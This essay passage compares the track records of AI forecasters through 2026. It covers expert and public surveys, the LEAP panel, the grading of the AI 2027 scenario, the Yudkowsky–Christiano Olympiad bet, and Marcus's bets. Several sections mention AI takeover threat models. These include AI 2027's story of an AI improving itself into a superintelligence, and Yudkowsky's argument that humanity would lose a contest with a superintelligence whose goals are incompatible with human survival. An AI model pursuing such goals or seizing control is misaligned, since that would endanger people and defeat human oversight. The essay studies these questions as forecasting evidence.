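Many of the tournament's participants had no special interest in AI. The website AI Digest surveyed a very different group. It asked 421 people, recruited mostly through X and its own newsletter, to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

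| Question | Latest figure the survey gave | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
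| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasts look much better than the tournament's, but the respondents were forecasting only about one year ahead, while the tournament's participants were forecasting nearly three. Some respondents also had new information, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

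The respondents were more excited about AI than almost anyone else, but their largest miss was underestimating revenue. Part of the miss came from the survey's starting figure for OpenAI, which was several months old. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

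Respondents overestimated both progress in repairing software and the public's worry about technology. Some had expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading political concern within the year.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. The average over the seven questions was about 77%, which is close to 80% but is weak evidence of good calibration because there were only seven answers. The hundred or so ranges for revenue, for example, were all checked against the same number.

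A few questions were more directly about danger. OpenAI rates how much its own models could contribute to several kinds of harm, and the survey asked whether those ratings would rise. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cyberattack rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would, and both did. The median was only 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which also happened. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give useful help to someone with only basic training in biology. The median for a rise in the persuasion rating was 40%, but nobody could score that forecast because OpenAI, which decides what it rates, dropped the category in April 2025.

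### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started a more systematic record in June 2025. For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute asks the same people new questions every month and will continue through 2028. The 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions.

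The experts have so far underestimated progress on most of the benchmarks with results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives their median forecast for FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems as 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score on FrontierMath was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

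Some of that jump may come from changes to the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so scores from before and after the correction aren't strictly comparable. But Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected, and AI passed that figure a year early, before the correction.

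In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within a few weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader of the post cautioned that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. Todd gives a figure of 53% for the end of 2025, though on a set of that size the difference between 33% and 53% is three problems.

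The panel has also forecast the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when a survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's forecast for December and close to the other two.

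By then the panellists were changing their minds. In the same survey they repeated a question from the previous summer about how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-point scale. On this scale credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times:

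| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved their forecasts about twice as far as the experts did, and ended up roughly where the experts had begun. On some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for AI reaching a time horizon of eight hours was 2028, against 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. The superforecasters' poor results on AI from 2022 may therefore be a bad predictor of their future accuracy. Good forecasters are supposed to learn from their mistakes, but the new forecasts can't be scored until their questions resolve.

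The panel's dates for artificial general intelligence are still distant. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that it exists, and a median date of 2050 if they ever do. The superforecasters' date was 2047. The definition is demanding, since a system must outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Even so, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions that experts have long tended to place such AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year. In 2026, both 2047 and 2050 fall within that range. Surveying the same people repeatedly should eventually show whether their date is getting closer or moving further away.

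LEAP's first report, published in November 2025, misinterpreted the answers to one of its questions. It stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI compresses years of research into days and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. But the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would, in December 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone who is certain that 30% will choose it should answer 30%, and so should someone who thinks 30% is just the most likely share. Neither answer is the probability that rapid progress will happen. Readers noticed the error, and the institute corrected the text within about two weeks. A judge can still score the answers in 2030, but only as forecasts of how the panellists will vote.

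### Unsolved mathematics

AI researchers have the longest record of any group, because the research organisation AI Impacts and its collaborators have surveyed them since 2016. The first survey asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after ChatGPT appeared, concluded that on the whole they had got the pace of progress "just right". The forecasts in the mid-2022 survey were less accurate. Researchers thought AI was years away from writing a decent school history essay, but it could do so within months.

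AI researchers' largest miss was in mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Their combined forecast was that AI would need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Problem. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for such a solution was about 2054, later than the 2050 implied by the 2023 survey.

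Both milestones arrived within about three years of the 2023 survey. In May 2026, AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old claim in geometry about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician says they would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a human had written it. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems. The effort reportedly used up to 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

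The typical researcher gave a 50% chance to a solution by 2054, but that median is hard to score because it doesn't show how much of the chance fell in the first two years. If the chance were the same every year, it would come to about 4% by September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that LEAP's experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040. On the same assumption, that is about 7% by September 2026. The likelihood ratio between the groups is less than 2 to 1, even before allowing for the panel's easier question. The Navier-Stokes result counts heavily against both forecasts but gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

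Survey dates also depend on how surveyors ask the question, so scoring researchers on a single date partly measures the effect of the questionnaire. Grace and her colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which a milestone would have a 50% chance, and the other half for the chance by a given year. The first method put machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The combined date for that milestone was 2047, but the date for full automation of every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, was 2116.

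A much cruder method did better on mathematics. In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should do the same at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recalls that listeners took this for a joke because it extrapolated from two points, and says the forecast now looks conservative. This is weak evidence for preferring Szegedy's method to the forecasts of a thousand researchers, because people have made many extrapolations from two points and repeat the ones that came out right.

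### Company leaders and everyone else

Todd's October 2026 article is the broadest comparison of the groups. He checks forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against the previous 18 months of events. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He suggests that a reader who took "six months" from these leaders to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

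Superforecasters were again among those who expected the slowest growth when forecasting revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which Todd counts among the most accurate forecasts, projected that the largest AI company would be earning less by September than Anthropic actually was.

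Todd reports that three of his five formal forecasts fell within his ranges, but that he greatly underestimated progress on the other two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem by the end of 2027. His only forecast that may prove too high is his median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026.

His explanation for the slow forecasts probably applies to many other people. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old and new trends. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in multiples. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who expects it to gain two more points each year predicts 10% three years later, while someone who expects it to keep doubling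 each year predicts 32%.

The verdict on company leaders is the least certain, because they rarely made forecasts that could be scored. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". He gave no probability or test, and the deadline has not passed. Extending the deadline in the same proportion as Todd's six months would give him until about the end of 2033. A rule that generous would make most optimists look good, although 2033 is still much earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050. Company leaders also see models before the public does, which should help them more with six-month forecasts than with ten-year ones.

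On the wider economy, the cautious groups have done better so far. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Most forecasters expected no large effect on jobs or output by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds that there hasn't been one. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, found a similar split in earlier Metaculus forecasts, which underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators. Anyone who picks a group for its record on benchmarks should therefore check its record on economic effects too.

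### Professions and worldviews

LEAP's experts disagree a great deal, but even their professions are a weak guide to their forecasts. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The institute compared each profession's forecasts with every other's, question by question, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical about AI than computer scientists, and people in the industry were not noticeably more excited.

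AI Digest's survey asked respondents when they expected machines to surpass people at everything, which allows a comparison closer to one between worldviews. Those who said 2030 or earlier did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who said later, who were ahead by a small margin that chance could easily explain. Epoch AI points out that the two groups need not have disagreed about benchmarks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that such machines are decades away, and a person could hold that view because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. That person could predict every score correctly and still expect a slow transformation.

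Hardly any of these questions concerned danger, and none were about what goals a trained system ends up with. In the 2022 tournament, the experts were both less surprised by AI's progress and more worried about extinction than the superforecasters. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from all causes, was 6%, against 1% for the superforecasters. But the two groups differed in many other ways, including how many of their members had been to an effective altruism meetup, so the experts' better foresight about progress may not explain their greater worry. When the institute compared individuals, those with better scores on the resolved questions were neither more nor less worried than the rest.

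## How have particular camps done when they put forecasts on record?

Comparing professions can't show which worldview has forecast best, but readers can directly check the forecasts that several of the best-known people in the dispute over AI risk have published under their own names. The AI Futures Project has published far more of these forecasts than anyone else.

### The grades for AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story about the next few years and wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy". In it, AI nearly takes over programming at the leading company by early 2027 and improves itself into a superintelligence by the end of that year. The story gives figures for revenue, computing power and benchmark scores, so readers could check much of the early part.

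In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast events were moving compared with the story. If something takes six months in the story and nine in reality, its "pace-of-progress multiplier" is 6/9, or about 67%. Their overall figure was roughly 65%.

| Subject | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
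| Yearly revenue rate of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Its lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 points, far short of the 13 the authors had expected. AI was also speeding up AI research less than in the story, mainly because the authors decided they had overestimated this effect at the start. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace.

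The group's grade for forecasting METR's time horizon depends on which prediction counts. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as on the graph it had published, which contained an error. If forecasters get credit only for what they publish, as in Dawid's approach, the grade should be 66%.

The method of averaging matters just as much. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged across categories, so computing counted only once, and got between 58% and 66%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, so their method gave their own work a lower grade. They explained, sensibly, that they are more certain about how much computing power companies will have than about what it will achieve.

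The choice of averaging rule moves the start of the takeoff to superintelligence by almost a year. The scenario puts it in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 84% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 25, and the takeoff begins in May 2027. At 58%, they become 36, and it begins in April 2028. If the group had published an averaging rule with the scenario, nobody would have had to choose between these dates afterwards.

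Lifland and Kokotajlo also found most of the story's descriptions on pace, though some were easy to get right. They admitted that one, about companies training models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it. A reader objected that they had never defined "frequently" in their prediction that companies would frequently update their models.

When the group graded the scenario again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. Part of the change may come from new grading rules, because the AI Futures Project had dropped from the grading its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and its computing predictions for late 2025. The net effect on the grade is unclear, since the computing predictions had mostly done well.

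The August review also recorded some clear misses. In the story, China's government recognizes the importance of AI in mid-2026 and brings the country's AI projects together, but the group found no sign that this had happened. The group's largest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. The group wondered whether it should have chosen a better one, and perhaps it should have, but any forecaster could say that after a miss.

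### Dates that moved both ways

The group's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) also changed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians since 2018. They define AGI as AI that can match the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The figures for April 2026 apply the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

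| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo did postpone his forecast, as several newspapers reported in the winter of 2025–26, but they mostly exaggerated the change by comparing his new median with 2027, which was the group's most likely single year at publication, not its median. Someone might give AGI an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, more than in any other year, and still have a median after 2029.

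Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly. Both forecasters lengthened their timelines later in 2025, when progress seemed slower than in the scenario and Lifland's model needed corrections. They shortened them in April 2026 because AI agents had improved at programming faster than they expected.

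By August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance that by November 2027 a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. He gave an 80% chance that this would happen between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, and his 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. If this still hasn't happened by May 2030, Kokotajlo will have missed badly, while Lifland's forecast will look ordinary because his median will have passed only four months earlier.

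### METR's estimate

In November, the group went from behind schedule to ahead of it. After spending 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which in proportional terms is a speedup of about 1.7 times (2 to the power of 0.8).

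Lifland and colleagues calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, in which AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The 1.7 covers all progress, including the part that comes from using more computing power, so it implies a larger speed-up in software research alone. If better software had supplied half of past progress, for example, AI would need to make software research 2.4 times as fast to speed up total progress by a factor of 1.7.

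The estimate surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of its model, the most aggressive one. The group named METR's report as the biggest reason for its new forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

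If the estimate is right, the model was badly wrong, but its error made the group's worldview more plausible. The group expects AI to speed up AI research, and the model would have underestimated how soon that would happen. Skeptics of this feedback loop would presumably have given the speed-up even less than 4%. None of them published a probability, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio.

But a judge couldn't yet rule that the 4% event had happened. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the measured acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and 80% of that, in proportional terms, is only about 1.3. METR thought the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are (Bot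 Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Many readers treated the finding as a turning point anyway. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

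A grader in February would have concluded that progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted, including in AI's effect on research. By November, a grader would have concluded that this effect was ahead of the forecast. Nobody observes the effect directly, and the group relies partly on its own estimates, so the reversal may reflect better measurement as much as faster progress. An outside grader with fixed dates and measures would have produced a more consistent verdict.

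### What a scenario leaves out

No grader could give *AI 2027* a log score, because it describes one path through the future without a probability for each step. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the authors tried to make the scenario as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They aimed to get the main points right but knew that many particulars were unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals the AI has in the story.

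The date wasn't quite a forecast either. It matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but his median had moved to 2028 by the time they published. Setting the story a year later would have taken a lot of work, so they mostly kept the original timeline.

Lifland also pointed out that a story can be too normal if it always follows the most likely next event. If a shocking development has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out of every month from April 2025 to December 2027. But the chance that it happens at least once in those 33 months is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. The scenario would therefore probably be wrong about the whole period, even though leaving the development out was the best guess for each month.

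Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has a good reputation for the same kind of forecasting. He wrote it in 2021, before ChatGPT. Alexander, his co-author on *AI 2027*, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who didn't check the date might take the earlier scenario for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. That is impressive, but it is a colleague's overall impression, which could be too generous if he remembers the hits more easily than the garbled parts.

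### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano have argued for years about whether AI will become dangerous suddenly or gradually. In late 2021 they looked for a question they could both forecast and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad. In his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and since he never gave a higher number, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

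AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which Yudkowsky had given 16% and Christiano 8%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, which Christiano called one bit of credit. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour. Someone who started with even odds on the two men should now give Yudkowsky 67%, if this is the only evidence. Yudkowsky would need to win five such bets in a row to reach 20 to 1.

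Even the 2 to 1 ratio depends on how a judge reads the exchange. Christiano explains on the page of the betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had at one point put the chance by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. He raised it to 8% after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds. A judge who used the earlier number would find a ratio of at least 4 to 1. Yudkowsky was forecasting whether the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025, and he objected to a rule that the AI had to be open-source before the contest began. Christiano accepted the market's ruling that AI had won gold.

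Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. In 2025, Google's and OpenAI's systems each solved five of the six problems, but not the hardest. Yudkowsky had given no probability for this, so Christiano's better forecast did not improve his score against Yudkowsky.

The main problem is that hardly anything in either worldview implied these numbers. Christiano wrote that he was testing an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. He also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, so he thought it had some bearing on the larger dispute. But one commenter thought that most people working on deep learning would have said more than 16%, and another gave 30%. The second commenter beat Yudkowsky by nearly 2 to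 1 without, as far as anyone knows, sharing his expectations of doom.

The medals may not have been much of a surprise anyway. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. If the exam had included one more very hard problem, the same systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would have gotten the credit.

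Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for better questions. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but found it hard to write terms under which Yudkowsky could win before 2045 unless the world was about to end. They also failed to find a clear disagreement on which Yudkowsky could make a surprising prediction. When the market resolved, one reader admitted to having lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

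### Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts

In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviewed Yudkowsky's past predictions. He thought that people worried about AI were deferring to Yudkowsky too much, and that Yudkowsky's record was mixed at best. In 1999, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably cause human extinction. In 2001, he thought his small institute might build an AI that surpassed people by around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that one team might leap far ahead of everyone else with a few insights and modest computers. The advances that followed took enormous computing power, and several companies made them at about the same time.

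Yudkowsky and others objected that Garfinkel's review held Yudkowsky to things he had written at about 20 and had since renounced. They also complained that it was a selection of failures. Garfinkel had acknowledged that he was focusing on the negative side, and nobody disputed that Yudkowsky had taken AI risk seriously long before most experts did.

The objection about age has some force against the 1999 and 2001 predictions, but not against what Yudkowsky said in the 2008 debate, when he was in his late twenties and already held much of his present view. The objection about selection is more serious. A list of one person's misses doesn't produce a likelihood ratio, because it leaves out what his rivals expected. Hanson, for instance, thought that people would probably copy human brains into computers before building AI by other means, and that prediction looks no better today than Yudkowsky's.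 Garfinkel's evidence is a good reason not to accept Yudkowsky's confidence on trust, but it gives much less reason to prefer any particular rival's account of what goals AI will have.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption and work

Narayanan and Kapoor made their main prediction in their 2025 essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly, and they expected more and more human work to be supervising and controlling AI.

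The evidence on adoption is mixed so far. Todd found that AI has not yet had a large effect on employment or output, which is what the normal-technology camp expected. But spending on AI has grown much faster than most people forecast. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reached a yearly revenue rate of $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion. A defender of the normal-technology view can reply that this is only about a third of one percent of American output, and that buying a tool is not the same as reorganising a company around it.

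Both sides have a point, but neither can win the argument because Narayanan and Kapoor never said how much adoption would count against their view. Their prediction about election forecasting is similarly incomplete, since they didn't say by what margin AI would have to beat trained humans or when to check.

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues restated the worldview as four theses when they announced a new research organisation, STABL. Two are their familiar claims about transformative AI and slow organisational change. The others are that institutions are valuable but need reform, and that society should rely on many defences against AI risk, with resilience at the centre. The 2025 essay had already counted transformative technologies such as electricity as normal, so the word "transformative" is mostly a change of emphasis, though a critic might see it as a retreat from "normal".

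Only the thesis about organisational change is a forecast, and it has no date or probability. Kapoor and colleagues could more easily be proved wrong about AI research. They argue that AI is improving quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, and that its performance on open-ended tasks is falling further behind. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it hardly counts against their argument. Lorica also cautions that the finding may not apply to more complex real-world work.

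Their own tests could count against them. They plan to keep repeating, with better models, the kind of test in which expert reviewers rejected papers by AI agents. Every round would produce a score if they published a probability that reviewers will accept a paper by a given date, but they haven't.

Kapoor and colleagues could also respond to the AI Futures Project's forecast about white-collar work. Suppose the group gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to automate all of that work before 2028, and Kapoor and colleagues give 2%. If such AI doesn't arrive in time, the likelihood ratio favours Kapoor and colleagues by about 2 to 1 (0.98/0.5), but if it does, the ratio is 25 to 1 against them.

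### Marcus's bets

Marcus has risked his reputation more than most sceptics. His bet with Brundage lists ten tasks for AI to manage by the end of 2027, including writing long programs without bugs and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. Brundage wins if AI manages at least eight. The bet gives the dispute a deadline and criteria, but it records only who won, so Marcus would get the same result whether AI managed seven tasks or none. If each man had also given a probability for each task, readers could see how far AI exceeded or fell short of what he expected.

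Marcus's offers to bet against Musk were even less informative. AI was not smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, so Marcus was right to doubt Musk's first prediction, but almost everyone else in the dispute doubted it too. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. If Marcus was 99% sure that Musk was wrong and Kokotajlo was 90% sure, the outcome favours Marcus over Kokotajlo by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. A sceptic could win every bet against the most extreme optimist without showing that scepticism is more accurate than a moderate view.

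Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", his best-known claim, but he gave no criteria for judging it. If he meant that AI would stop improving at difficult tasks, he was badly wrong about mathematics and programming. He can answer that he meant reliability and real understanding, which he still finds lacking. Readers could have checked that answer if he had forecast how often AI would make things up in 2026.

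### How much each camp has exposed to scoring

These records differ more in how much they allow a judge to score than in how often the forecasters were right.

| Camp | Main forecasts on record | What a judge would still need |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A scenario full of figures, and dates with ranges that it revises every few months | Grading rules fixed beforehand and an outside grader |
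| Yudkowsky | 16% for Olympiad gold, and extinction if anyone builds superintelligence | A dated forecast that follows from his account of AI's aims |
| Christiano | 8% for Olympiad gold, 4% for the hardest problem, and rough odds of a takeover | Exact criteria for a takeover, and earlier signs of one |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow adoption, and no meaningful advantage for AI in forecasting elections | Measures, dates and probabilities |
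| Marcus | Ten tasks for AI by the end of 2027 | A probability for each task |

The AI Futures Project has made the most errors in this group because it has made the most forecasts. Counting its misses without allowing for the number of forecasts would reward the camps that stayed vague. Narayanan and Kapoor have fewer misses to explain, but their record also gives an undecided reader much less reason to move towards their view.

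Outsiders can sometimes make a vague forecast more precise. Anthropic had said that it expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* set more exact criteria for this prediction and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but asks for more precise ones and for intermediate ones that can be checked sooner. Because there is now a rival probability and a deadline, readers can soon learn something from the outcome, though Anthropic could still dispute criteria it didn't write.

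To test a worldview about AI risk, forecasts also have to be about the right subject. Most of the forecasts that could prove the AI Futures Project wrong are about the speed of progress, and the same is true of Marcus, who expects slower progress. Yudkowsky's winning bet was about a mathematics contest. Hardly any of these forecasts concern what a trained system would aim at. One exception is the 10% or 20% probability that Lifland remembers giving to the AI's goals in the story, but nobody has said how to check it.

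## Can near-term forecasts show who is right about catastrophe?

Near-term forecasts have not yet shown whose estimates of catastrophe to trust. The most direct evidence comes from the 2022 tournament on existential risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

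Giving more weight to the more accurate participants would therefore produce much the same estimate of the danger as weighting everyone equally. This counts against the idea that people who fear extinction are simply bad forecasters, and equally against the idea that good forecasters can see a danger that others miss. It doesn't show that the camps are equally right, since estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred can't all be close to what the evidence supports.

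The institute could also have missed a real relationship because it used only 38 questions. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to pass the usual significance test. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores, and the true correlation between forecasting skill and worry were 0.25, the correlation between scores and worry would be only about 0.125 and would probably have failed that test.

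The questions were also a poor match for the subject. Many were about things like the price of hydrogen, and all resolved within about three years. When the next batch closes in 2030, the institute will be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky has an argument that would make even thousands of such questions irrelevant. An amateur playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster. But the amateur can predict who will win. Yudkowsky thinks that in a contest with a superintelligence, nobody can similarly predict what it would do or in which year, but it is clear that humanity would lose. If so, someone could get every question about benchmarks and revenue wrong and still be right about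 catastrophe.

Some outcomes are easier to predict than the path to them, so the argument can't be dismissed as an excuse. But people can predict the result of a chess game because the players have ratings based on earlier games. Under the Elo system, which chess organisations use, a player rated d points above their opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. There is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence from which to calculate a similar rating.

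The chess example also assumes a conflict, since the aim of the game is to beat the other player. Christiano, Belrose and Pope could all accept that a superintelligence would win a fight with humanity and still disagree with Yudkowsky about how likely training is to produce a system whose goals are incompatible with human survival. A forecaster can't estimate that probability from the fact that stronger players win.

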